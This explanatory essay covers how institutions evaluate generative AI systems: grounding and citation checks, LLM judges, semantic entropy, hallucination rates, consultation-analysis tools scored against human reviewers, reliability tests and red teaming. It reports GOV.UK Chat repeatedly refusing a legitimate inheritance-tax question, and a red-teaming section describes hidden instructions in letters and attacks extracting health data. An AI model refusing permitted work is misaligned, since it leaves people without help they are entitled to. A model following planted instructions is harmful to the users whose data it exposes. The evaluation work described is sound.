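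A woman writes, "I'm 70 and live with my sister. Can I get the Winter Warmth Grant?" The assistant links to the grant's page and replies, "Yes. People aged 66 or over can get £300. Apply by 31 March." But she can't claim the grant because her sister has been receiving it since October. A grader who checks only the age, amount and deadline will miss this error, since the page supports all three.

The omission could have arisen in two ways. If the search returned "What you'll get" but missed "Who cannot claim", the model never received the exception. A judge that compares the answer only with the retrieved sections would not receive it either, so it would pass the answer. If the search returned both sections, the model left the exception out, and engineers need to change the instructions instead of the search.

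An ideal answer written by an expert can expose both faults. DSIT's record lists factual precision and factual recall among the measures for GOV.UK Chat. In their simplest form these are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct facts in the answer}}{\text{all facts in the answer}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{ideal facts that the answer includes}}{\text{all ideal facts}}$$

The ideal answer here contains four facts: the age, the amount, the deadline and the household rule. The assistant's answer has 100% precision (3/3) and 75% recall (3/4). An answer that included the household rule but omitted the deadline would also have 75% recall, but it would have warned her that she might not qualify. It is therefore better to mark some facts as essential and fail any answer that lacks one. The bank from earlier sections could likewise fail any summary from its complaint assistant that omits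 a death. For the grant, the best response is probably to ask whether anyone she lives with already gets it.

Readers can't easily catch such omissions because nothing in the answer looks wrong. The Department for Education's *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026) found that search engines' AI answers could be "incomplete in ways that matter", especially for people who don't know what to ask. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports a similar problem with general chatbots, several of which presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute tested general models, most of them now superseded, on more than 22,000 generated questions about public services. The models were mostly accurate but occasionally badly wrong, and became less accurate when researchers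 made them more concise. An institution that wants short answers should therefore test them separately from long ones.

A groundedness check also relies on the documents being right. If the government moved the grant's deadline to 28 February and nobody updated the page, an answer giving 31 March would be grounded but false. A model that produced the new date from its training would give a true but ungrounded answer. Most institutions would still be wise to reject the ungrounded answer, because they couldn't tell it from a lucky guess.

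### Checking the citations

The easiest check on a citation is confirming that the source exists. In a retrieval system, ordinary software can compare each link in the answer with the pages the search returned and delete any link that doesn't match. This stops the assistant from citing sources that don't exist, like the invented court cases that have turned up in legal filings.

A real link may not support the sentence next to it. SourceCheckup, a 2025 research project, tested whether the sources that language models cited for medical statements supported those statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, answers with valid links weren't always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. To check support, an institution has to split the answer into separate claims and look for each one in its cited source. Staff can do this for a sample of answers, and a language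 model can do it for all of them, though the model may accept a near match, such as "over 66" where the page has "66 or over".

*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a test of whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation and what she intends to do. A page can support a claim word for word but be last year's edition or apply only in England. The Winter Warmth answer links to a real page that supports every claim, so it would pass the tests of existence and support. It fails on adequacy because the section it relies on isn't enough for someone who shares a home. Adequacy is hard to automate as a test because it requires knowing things about the reader that she may not have mentioned.

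### Using a model as the judge

LLM judges can grade thousands of answers affordably, but the result depends on what the judge counts. In GOV.UK Chat's public code, *Add faithfulness metric* by project developer chaecramb (2025) describes a judge that lists the facts in the retrieved documents, lists the claims in the answer, and marks each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know) according to whether it agrees with those facts. The score is the share of claims marked "yes" or "idk".

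If an answer makes ten claims, of which the documents support six, contradict one and don't mention three, this judge gives it a score of 90%. A stricter judge that counted only supported claims would give it 60%. A report could reasonably call either score "groundedness". The lenient rule, which the developers took from the testing tool DeepEval, makes some sense for finding contradictions. It is a poor way to find invented details, because the judge usually marks a detail that the documents never mention as "idk", which doesn't lower the score.

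When the developers tried the judge on an answer about passport applications, a bug in their test command meant that the judge received no documents. Every verdict it returned was "idk", which produced a perfect score of 1.0, and the generated explanation was that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context". Another developer found the bug in January 2026. It affected a command that developers ran by hand, so it isn't evidence that the published 90% was wrong. But it suggests testing the judge on cases that should score low. Staff can withhold the documents, swap in an unrelated page or change £300 to £500, and check whether the score falls.

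An institution should also compare the judge's grades with those of experts, answer by answer. Suppose experts find that 900 of 1,000 answers are good. The judge wrongly fails 40 of the good answers and wrongly passes 40 of the bad ones, so it also passes 900 in total. Its overall score is right, but it has missed 40% of the bad answers. The institution could use the judge to track the average, but not to decide which answers reach the public.

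A judge may also share the errors of the model it grades, particularly if both learned from much of the same text. The GOV.UK Chat code uses an OpenAI model to grade answers from Anthropic's Claude. Using a different company's model probably helps somewhat, but not when the documents are out of date or the retrieval missed a section, because the judge works from the same faulty evidence.

### Comparing several answers

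Another method needs neither documents nor an ideal answer. The institution asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "31 March" and "the last day of March" count as the same answer, and then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the simplest form of the measure is

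$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

A score of zero means that all the answers agree, and higher scores mean more disagreement.

Suppose staff ask a model ten times for the Winter Warmth Grant's deadline, which really is 31 March, and decline to show any answer whose entropy is above 0.5. (The threshold and the results are invented.)

| Dates in the ten answers | Entropy | Action | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
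| 31 March (10) | 0 | Show | Right |
| 31 March (9), 30 April (1) | 0.33 | Show | Right |
| 31 March (5), 30 April (3), 31 January (2) | 1.03 | Decline | Right |
| 30 April (10) | 0 | Show | Wrong |

The method works well in the third case, where half the answers were wrong and a user who asked once could easily have received a false date. It fails in the last case, where the model repeats the same error every time and the entropy is as low as it would be for a correct answer. This might happen if the deadline was 30 April the year before and most of the model's training text gives that date.

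Farquhar and colleagues say they aimed to detect only a subset of hallucinations, which they call confabulations and define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the method detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens, and that declining to answer high-entropy questions raised accuracy on the rest.

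The method also has practical drawbacks. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and the temperature has to be above zero, or the answers will nearly always agree. Correct answers can also differ in meaning. If five answers explain how to apply online and five explain how to apply by post, the entropy is 0.69 and the system declines a question it could have answered. The method is also likely to miss omissions. If the search misses the household rule, all ten answers will probably leave it out and therefore agree.

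### Letting the system decline

All these checks are more useful if the system can withhold an answer that fails them. GOV.UK Chat can decline to answer when it routes the question, when it finds too little guidance, or when its draft breaks a rule. But refusals can also leave users without help. The Which? writer asked it three times how to reduce inheritance tax and got no answer. On the third attempt, a message said the response didn't meet the assistant's content guidelines, and rewording the question didn't help. A user who is refused may well turn to a general chatbot, although the Government Digital Service found its own assistant more accurate than widely used consumer ones on questions about government.

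Language models tend to answer even when they lack the information. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives a common explanation, which is that training rewards a fluent answer more than a well-judged decision not to give one. How strong the tendency is varies a lot between current models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from an independent benchmarking firm, measures it with a "hallucination rate":

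$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator includes only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partial answer. It isn't the share of all the model's answers that are false.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy on the test in late 2026, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, was 67. Out of 1,000 questions, it therefore got about 790 right and 120 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 90. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 210 questions it didn't get right, was about 57%, even though it got only 12% of all the questions wrong.

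Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B was next, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a low rate doesn't require wide knowledge. A system that declined every question, for example, would have a rate of zero.

Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. A more cautious model might get 500 of the 1,000 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 480, for a rate of 4%. It would give 100 fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2 but leave 390 more questions without a full answer. It would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as no answer. That is plausible when someone asks whether a benefit claim would break the law, but much less so when they ask about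 a library's opening hours.

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall, while GOV.UK Chat and the bank's complaint assistant answer from documents, so neither institution can assume these rates apply. Each has to run its own test with questions its documents can't answer. The bank could delete the disputed amount from fifty complaint letters and count how many summaries still state an amount.

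## How is a system's work measured against people's?

An institution can check a benefit rate against official guidance, but many of the jobs it gives to generative AI have no such reference, including sorting responses to public consultations. When a British government department consults on a new policy, staff read the written responses, list the points people make (known as themes) and record which themes each response raises. Because there is no answer key, evaluators compare a tool's results with those of people who have done the same work.

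Two government tools now do much of this sorting. The Department for Transport developed the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) assesses it. The second tool, Consult, is the subject of *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI products for departments. Both tools propose a list of themes, which officials edit and approve. Language models then assign the approved themes to each response.

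### Precision, recall and F1

The Incubator for AI gives a simple example. Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, and a reviewer assigns A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes match the reviewer's, so its precision is 100%. It found two of the reviewer's three themes, so its recall is 67%. The F1 score combines the two in a number from 0 to 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.667}{1 + 0.667} = 0.8$$

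An ordinary average would give a similar figure, 0.83, but the gap widens when one of the two figures is low. Suppose a tool assigned all 15 themes on a list to a response that raised only three. Its recall would be 100% and its precision 20%. The ordinary average would be 0.60, while F1 would be 0.33.

If Consult had assigned A, B and C and the reviewer only A and B, precision and recall would swap and F1 would still be 0.8. The score measures how closely two sets of labels agree, and it can't show which set is right. Evaluators can therefore also use it to compare two people.

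F1 ignores the themes that neither the tool nor the reviewer assigned, which makes it a harder test than the plain rate of agreement. If a response raises two of 15 themes, a tool that assigned nothing would still agree with the reviewer about the other 13, or 87% of the list. In one test, CAT's agreement rate was 93% and its F1 was 0.75.

Both teams calculate F1 for each response and then average the scores. When neither the system nor the people gave a response a theme, the Incubator for AI leaves it out, while CAT's evaluators score it as 1. Scoring these responses as 1 changed CAT's results by at most one percentage point, but it could inflate a tool's score if many people had left the question blank or written "no comment".

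### CAT's blind and non-blind tests

In a blind evaluation, human judges give their own answers without seeing the system's. CAT's evaluators ran one on 11 questions with about 9,100 responses, which researchers and paid online workers had sorted. The evaluators also ran a non-blind evaluation on live consultations, in which officials and researchers looked at CAT's answer, read a sample of the responses and changed whatever they disagreed with. The evaluators then compared CAT's original answer with the corrected one.

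| Results published in December 2025 | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Finding themes: recall | 75% | 90% |
| Finding themes: precision | 50% | 91% |
| Assigning themes: recall | 90% | 93% |
| Assigning themes: precision | 71% | 96% |
| Assigning themes: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Precision changed the most. In the blind test, half the themes CAT found had no match in the people's lists. The Department for Transport points out that these could be themes the people missed, points they thought too minor to list, or hallucinations, and its evaluation didn't separate the three. When people edited CAT's list instead of writing their own, they kept about nine in ten of its themes. This could be because reviewers tend to accept plausible themes they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

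The rise from 0.75 to 0.93 would also happen if the live consultations were easier, or if CAT had improved in the meantime. The blind and live tests of assigning themes had no questions in common. The blind test used three questions from a consultation on transport strategy and eight from data that the Turing Institute had collected from online workers. The live test used six questions about booking driving tests and one from a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. The department also upgraded its models and methods during the pilots. These results don't show how much of the rise came from reviewers following CAT's answer.

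The figures for finding themes can be compared more closely because both tests included the transport strategy consultation. Recall averaged 75% on the consultation's three questions in the blind test and was 84% on its 19 questions in the live test. Precision was about 60% in the blind test and 89% in the live test. A change of subject can't explain that gap, but the scoring may explain some of it. An LLM judge decided which themes matched in the blind test, while a theme counted as correct in the live test if reviewers made little or no change to it.

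### How strongly people follow a suggestion

An experiment that isolates the influence of a suggestion has to keep the material the same and change only whether people see the suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 online workers, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five workers labelled each of 200 excerpts without help. Other groups of five labelled the same excerpts after seeing suggestions from GPT-4. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it.

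GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against workers who had no help and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. Its labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from the change in people's answers. The workers also agreed with each other more when they saw the suggestions. All five applied only 8% of GPT-4's labels without help, but 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they have all seen the same suggestion.

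Some of this influence may have been useful, because a good suggestion can point out something a reader missed. The workers weren't experts, and Schroeder and colleagues say specialists might resist more. CAT's reviewers knew the policy area, so the increase of 0.32 is a reason for caution about non-blind scores in general, not an estimate of how much CAT gained.

People also seem to follow other people's judgments. When CAT's evaluators prepared their blind data, two researchers separately sorted 50 responses to one question. They agreed at 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. On two other questions, each researcher reviewed a tenth of the other's finished work, and agreement was 0.99. The questions may have differed in difficulty, but so large a gap suggests that checking an answer is a very different task from producing one.

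### Consult's welfare test

The Incubator for AI tested Consult in 2025 on a consultation about disability benefits and support for getting into work. A group of 125 people reviewed the themes it assigned to 87,738 responses, counting each answer to one of the 17 questions as a response. In one phase, two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 responses, and their F1 with each other was 0.710. In the next phase, a single reviewer checked each of the other 70,738 responses, and Consult's F1 with the reviewer was 0.816. The single reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged 73% of the time, while the paired reviewers gave identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult performed at least as well as a human process.

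But reviewers in both phases saw Consult's themes before they chose their own. The test therefore didn't measure how well people agree when they start with only the response and the list of themes, as they would in a human process. Consult's suggestions probably raised both scores, by unknown amounts.

The design also favours the tool when reviewers correct its draft in different ways. Suppose Consult assigns A and B, one reviewer adds C and the other adds D. Consult's F1 with each reviewer is 0.8, but the reviewers' F1 with each other is only 0.67. Consult appears to agree with people better than they agree among themselves, even though both reviewers thought its answer was incomplete. If both had added C, their F1 with each other would have been 1, higher than Consult's 0.8. Consult's lead in the welfare test may therefore mean only that reviewers often made different corrections to the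 same draft.

The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. A smaller test in the annex, in which Consult sorted responses from a campaign website, shows how much the phase can matter. In the earlier phase, two people reviewed each response. Consult's F1 was about 0.46 with one set of reviewers and 0.42 with the other, slightly below the reviewers' F1 of about 0.48 with each other. In the later phase, which used single reviewers, Consult scored about 0.86. Comparing that score with the reviewers' earlier 0.48 would wrongly suggest that Consult was far ahead of people.

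Those low early scores count against the idea that reviewers accept whatever they see, since they must have changed a great many of Consult's labels. The welfare test supports a more modest claim, that reviewers usually found Consult's themes acceptable. That is useful to know if people will check every response anyway, but it is weaker support for letting Consult replace people who would have started from scratch.

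A comparison can also favour a tool by giving it more chances to match. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* announced that, in a 2025 review of the water industry, Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match and the groups had one. If "agreed" means the same in both figures, Consult matched the groups at most about 69% of the time on average. Its rates of agreement with the two groups add up to 83% plus the share of cases where it matched both. That share can't exceed 55%, because the groups also agree with each other in those cases, so the sum is at most 138% and the average at most 69%. The F1 scores in the same announcement are a fairer comparison, at 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult with each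 group and 0.74 between the groups.

### Why careful people disagree

The themes in the welfare consultation included a safety net for people trying work and a clearer benefits system. Suppose someone writes, "I'd try a job if I knew I could get my benefits back." One reviewer might assign only the safety net theme, while another might also assign the clearer system theme because the writer seems not to know the current rules. Both reviewers are being careful, but they differ over how much to infer. CAT's reviewers raised the same issue when they complained that the tool sometimes "read too much between the lines".

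People also disagree about how finely to divide a subject. Some of CAT's users struggled to decide whether to use one theme for accessible travel or a separate theme for each type of transport. Other disagreements come from mistakes, which are likely when someone has been reading responses all day.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports similar trouble in a branch of linguistics that studies how writers express attitudes. Overall agreement was too low for the researchers to trust either human or machine labels for training a classifier. Yet the model did better than trainee linguists and about as well as a senior researcher. The study recommends checking a model's labels against a high-quality benchmark for each new use.

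If the experts disagree, a tool can't realistically reach an F1 of 1, and its score relative to people depends on which people the evaluators choose. Online workers had labelled eight of the questions in CAT's blind data, and on all eight CAT agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other. Two of the department's researchers had worked separately on only one blind question, where they agreed at 0.77 and CAT's agreement was 0.60. That comparison covers only 50 responses, but it should matter more than the other eight to a department that would otherwise give the job to its researchers.

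### When the ranking matters more than the labels

Officials mostly want to know which points came up most often, and a tool can mislabel many individual responses without changing that ranking. If it wrongly adds a theme to 20 responses and misses it in 20 others, the theme's count stays the same. In the welfare test, the Incubator for AI looked at the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses to their question. Reviewers' corrections moved a theme by half a place in the ranking on average, and no theme moved more than three places.

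Errors don't cancel out when the tool keeps getting the same theme wrong. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. For one question, reviewers removed Consult's most common theme from 84 responses and added its second most common theme to 70, so the two themes swapped ranks.

These rankings also come from reviewers who had seen the tool's answer. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the number of excerpts labelled as basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19 when workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, so seeing suggestions can change a ranking too. CAT's blind test is better evidence. CAT's order of themes had an average correlation of 0.86 with the people's order, where 1 means the same order. The correlation fell to 0.51 on a question where most themes had nearly the same count.

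Near ties are common. In the welfare consultation, reported in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025), two themes on one question have 484 and 483 responses, and two on another have 741 each. Officials can learn nothing from the order of such themes. Even a clear lead may not reflect the public's views, because respondents choose to take part. Guidance within the Department for Transport therefore recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages, though the Department for Work and Pensions printed percentages to one decimal place.

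A ranking is the wrong measure when a rare point matters. One response out of thousands may identify a legal problem with a policy, so CAT lists rare themes separately as "golden insights". Similarly, the bank's complaint assistant could rank bereavement correctly among complaint topics and still miss the death of this customer's husband.

### Showing how uncertain the results are

CAT's developers wanted to show users how far to trust its figures, and first tried using the model's token probabilities. For each theme and response, the model produces "True" or "False", and the developers expected lower probabilities for wrong answers. But the probabilities were very high every time, even when reviewers thought the answer was wrong. The Department for Transport explains that the probability reflects the model's confidence in producing that word after that prompt, not its confidence that the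 theme is present.

They chose bootstrap intervals instead. Suppose CAT assigns a theme to 60 of 200 responses, or 30%. Software draws 200 responses at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, and recalculates the percentage. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results, here about 24% to 36%. The range is easy for users to understand and discourages them from treating 30% as exact.

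The interval covers only the uncertainty from having one set of responses and not another, not labelling errors. If CAT was wrong about 20 of the 60 responses, the correct figure is 20%, well outside the interval, because every random draw repeats the same mistakes. The problem gets worse in larger consultations because the interval narrows however many labels are wrong. With 25,600 responses, the average for each question in the driving test consultation, it would run from about 29.4% to 30.6%. A department could add a more useful range by having people sort a random sample without seeing CAT's labels, then estimating from it how often CAT over-counts or under-counts each theme.

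CAT also writes a short rationale for each theme it creates or merges. Users valued these rationales because they could trace a final theme back to earlier versions. The rationales help a reviewer find a bad merge quickly, but they have the usual weaknesses of generated explanations.

### Setting a pass mark before the test

The Department for Work and Pensions considers an AI tool good quality if people agree with it at least as often as they agree with each other, and it used the 0.71 from the welfare test as the benchmark. A relative standard is sensible because some material is much harder to sort. Agreement between reviewers in Consult's tests ranged from about 0.48 to 0.81, so a fixed pass mark of 0.7 would be too high for some consultations and too low for others. However, the benchmark was weak because it came from people who had seen the tool's answer.

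An institution should also choose its standard before it sees the score, because there are so many standards that an evaluator who chooses afterwards can nearly always find one the tool meets. In the Scottish test, Makinson and colleagues found an F1 of 0.76 and called it good, citing websites that variously defined a good score as above 0.7 or between 0.8 and 0.9. But in an earlier, unpublished test of Consult, two reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other, and 0.76 would have failed by that standard. The two figures come from different consultations, and the team acknowledged that a proper comparison needed two reviewers per response.

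A bank that wanted to sort complaints by topic could start by fixing the list of topics, the model version and the instructions. Two experienced handlers would then sort the same 300 randomly chosen letters, without seeing the assistant's answers or each other's. Before anyone calculated a score, the bank would write down a rule such as this one (the numbers are invented):

- The handlers' F1 with each other is at least 0.65.
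- The assistant's average F1 with the handlers is no more than 0.03 below that figure.
- The assistant finds at least 95% of the letters that either handler marked as a bereavement.

The handlers must reach a minimum level of agreement because matching people who barely agree is weak evidence that a tool works. If they fall short, the bank should rewrite its topic definitions and start again. Bereavement has its own condition because a tool can score well on average and still have a serious weakness. Even between whole questions, CAT's blind F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. With only 300 letters, there may be too few bereavements to test this properly, so the bank would probably need to add more and score those separately.

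A pass applies only to the version tested. The Department for Transport had to rework CAT's prompts and evaluate it again whenever it upgraded the models. The Department also acknowledges that its developers may have fitted CAT to the test data by using the same data repeatedly. If the bank's assistant fails and engineers adjust it, the handlers should sort a new set of letters for the next test.

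## How do institutions find the conditions under which a system fails?

An average score can hide a group of cases that a system handles badly. Suppose the bank's complaint assistant summarises 950 of 1,000 test letters correctly, a score of 95%. If 80 of the letters are photographs of handwriting, and 40 of the 50 bad summaries come from those, the assistant fails on half the handwritten letters and about 1% of the typed ones.

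Testers therefore break scores down by type of input. They also measure consistency and robustness, which accuracy leaves out. Consistency is how far a system gets the same result when it repeats a task. An assistant that omits every bereavement is perfectly consistent, even though it is wrong each time. Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change.

### Repeating the same task

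If a system gets each letter right on 90% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets a given letter right five times in a row is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Another system might also score 90% because it gets nine letters in ten right every time and the tenth wrong every time. It would get 90% of the letters right five times in a row. The first system can fail on any letter, but the bank can find out what kind of letter the second gets wrong and send those letters to staff, which makes the second much easier to manage.

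Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for agents. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One set of 165 tasks, called GAIA, involves jobs such as finding facts online and reading files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings or issues refunds under the airline's rules. Each agent attempted every task five times. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$ and $T$ is the number of tasks, the consistency score is

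$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent completed 80% of the tasks and scored 0.85 for consistency. The least accurate completed only 17% but scored 0.80, because it usually failed on every attempt. Another agent completed 50% and scored 0.55. A bank that looked only at consistency would therefore prefer the agent that completed 17% of the tasks to the one that completed 50%.

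Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress brought only small gains in reliability, although newer models were clearly more accurate. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Whether the overall gains are small depends somewhat on the scale. Scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, so the best agent falls short of a perfect 1 by less than half as much as the worst. The results also leave out newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which the team had not yet evaluated. Still, they are good reason for a deployer to retest consistency after an upgrade, even if accuracy has improved.

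A tester can easily miss a rare failure in five runs. An error that occurs in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of not appearing in five, and a tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Few institutions can run that many tests for every case, so it makes sense to reserve long series of runs for cases where one failure would do serious harm.

Tests can also contain errors. The formula in an early version of the Princeton paper gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they could access or from public websites. It fixed these problems, and it used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. An institution should have staff read some of its own failed and passed cases before relying on the overall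 score.

### Changing the words

To test robustness to wording, the Princeton team had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. One reworded question was "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The robustness score is the accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. With a score of 0.90, an agent that completed 80% of the original tasks would complete 72% of the reworded ones.

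The agents seemed to cope better with broken tools than with rephrasing. When software made a fifth of tool calls fail, for instance by timing out, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but the design of the test may explain much of it. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a rising chance of success, so only about 2% of calls end in a failure the agent has to handle. A bank should also test what its agent does when the account database is down for several hours.

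Rewording a test input can accidentally change its meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct. A model's imitation of a hurried customer's letter may also be tidier than a real one, so the bank should include real letters in its tests, with personal details removed. Testers usually make one change at a time, while a real letter may combine typing errors, irrelevant stories and a paragraph in another language.

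Models need separate tests in each language because they learn from much more text in some languages than in others. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference in accuracy between two languages, although the models tended to make the same mistakes on the hardest questions. This is reassuring for exam questions, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would handle a letter from a distressed customer who switches languages halfway through. Safety rules also need testing in each language. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a joint exercise on this by government institutes from several countries.

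### Removing or contradicting the facts

Changing the facts in an input usually lowers accuracy more than changing its wording. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) tested both kinds of change on small models. Replacing professional medical terms with everyday ones lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points for the open-source models and had no effect on GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy. Adding false content lowered accuracy by about 7 points for the open-source models and about 8 for GPT-4.1 Nano.

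Removing the right answer can do much more damage than that. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini's from 96% to 79%. Llama 3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%, and the other three models lost between 26 and 37 points.

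Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Some of the drop may reflect exam technique, since "none of the others" is often a filler option. Either explanation is a problem for a hospital, because diagnosing a patient doesn't start from a list of four options that includes the right one.

Those models are now old. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan et al., 2026) reports a similar test of 17 models, including GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It used difficult real cases from a medical journal, each with three wrong options and "None of the Above". GPT-5.2 rejected all the wrong options about 50% of the time, compared with about 30% for the older GPT-4o. When the last option instead read "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time, and when it read "I need assistance", 20%. An institution that relies on a model to pass difficult cases to staff should therefore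 test several wordings of that instruction.

Contradictory evidence can also cause failures. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 clinical cases, each in a clean version and an altered one. In 40 of the cases, the altered version had the patient contradict the test results. When one patient firmly denied drinking, although blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver disease, GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgments it had got right in the clean versions of these cases, compared with 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek. There were few reversals (nine for GPT-5 and about two for DeepSeek), so the ranking could change in a larger test.

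GPT-5 was almost unaffected by irrelevant details in the same study, so testers can't assume that a model that handles one kind of change well will handle another. Specialist training did not help either. A small Qwen model reversed 50% of its correct judgments after further training on medical text, compared with 27% before. A compressed Qwen model looked very stable, with about 5% reversed, but it extracted so little from the altered cases that Shen and colleagues consider its stability meaningless. Testers should always read a robustness score alongside the model's baseline accuracy.

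When a question lacks essential information, a correct answer can be a sign of a problem. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from 175 medical questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without them. GPT-5 still picked the right option 38% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing, which suggests that it used shortcuts or had seen some of the questions before. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3%, mostly because it refused to answer, which was the safest behaviour.

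The bank could run the same kind of test by withholding the account history or supplying two conflicting fee schedules. The system should point out the problem, so graders need a category for that in addition to "right" and "wrong". This test covers only the gaps and conflicts that the testers thought to create.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. Unlike the tests above, which apply changes planned beforehand, red teaming lets testers adapt to the system's responses. A tester might hide an instruction in a complaint letter, pretend to be a manager, or keep pressing the system over twenty messages. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that single changes to medical questions cut accuracy by at most 17% of its original level, while misleading context added in follow-up messages cut it by more than 30% on average.

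Software can do some of this work. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports automated red teaming of 15 models. Under attack, the median model gave wrong answers to 94% of the exam questions it had first answered correctly, and the attacks drew out protected health information in more than 86% of the privacy scenarios. These figures aren't error rates for ordinary patients, because the attacks searched for whatever would make the models fail.

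A red team can prove that a system has a weakness but not that none remain, as the outside testers of GOV.UK Chat acknowledged. The results also depend on who is on the team. Security specialists know how to insert hidden instructions, but an experienced complaint handler is more likely to think of testing a message from a widow who mentions the death in her last line. The bank needs both, and it should keep every successful attack as a permanent test case.

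### What deployers learned in Singapore

Most published tests examine a model, but a deployer needs to know about the whole system around it. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tried to close this gap. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the pilot in February 2025 and paired organisations that already used generative AI with specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports that more than 33 companies from 10 industries took part. The organisers published 17 case studies in May 2025.

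The participants found that the risks depended heavily on the setting. A hospital can tolerate fewer errors than the operator of a customer service chatbot, and even the same application may need different tests in another culture or language. They also found that connecting a model to an institution's data and systems creates more places where something can go wrong. In the complaint assistant, for example, the software that reads the photograph of a letter might make the error, and testing only the language model would miss it.

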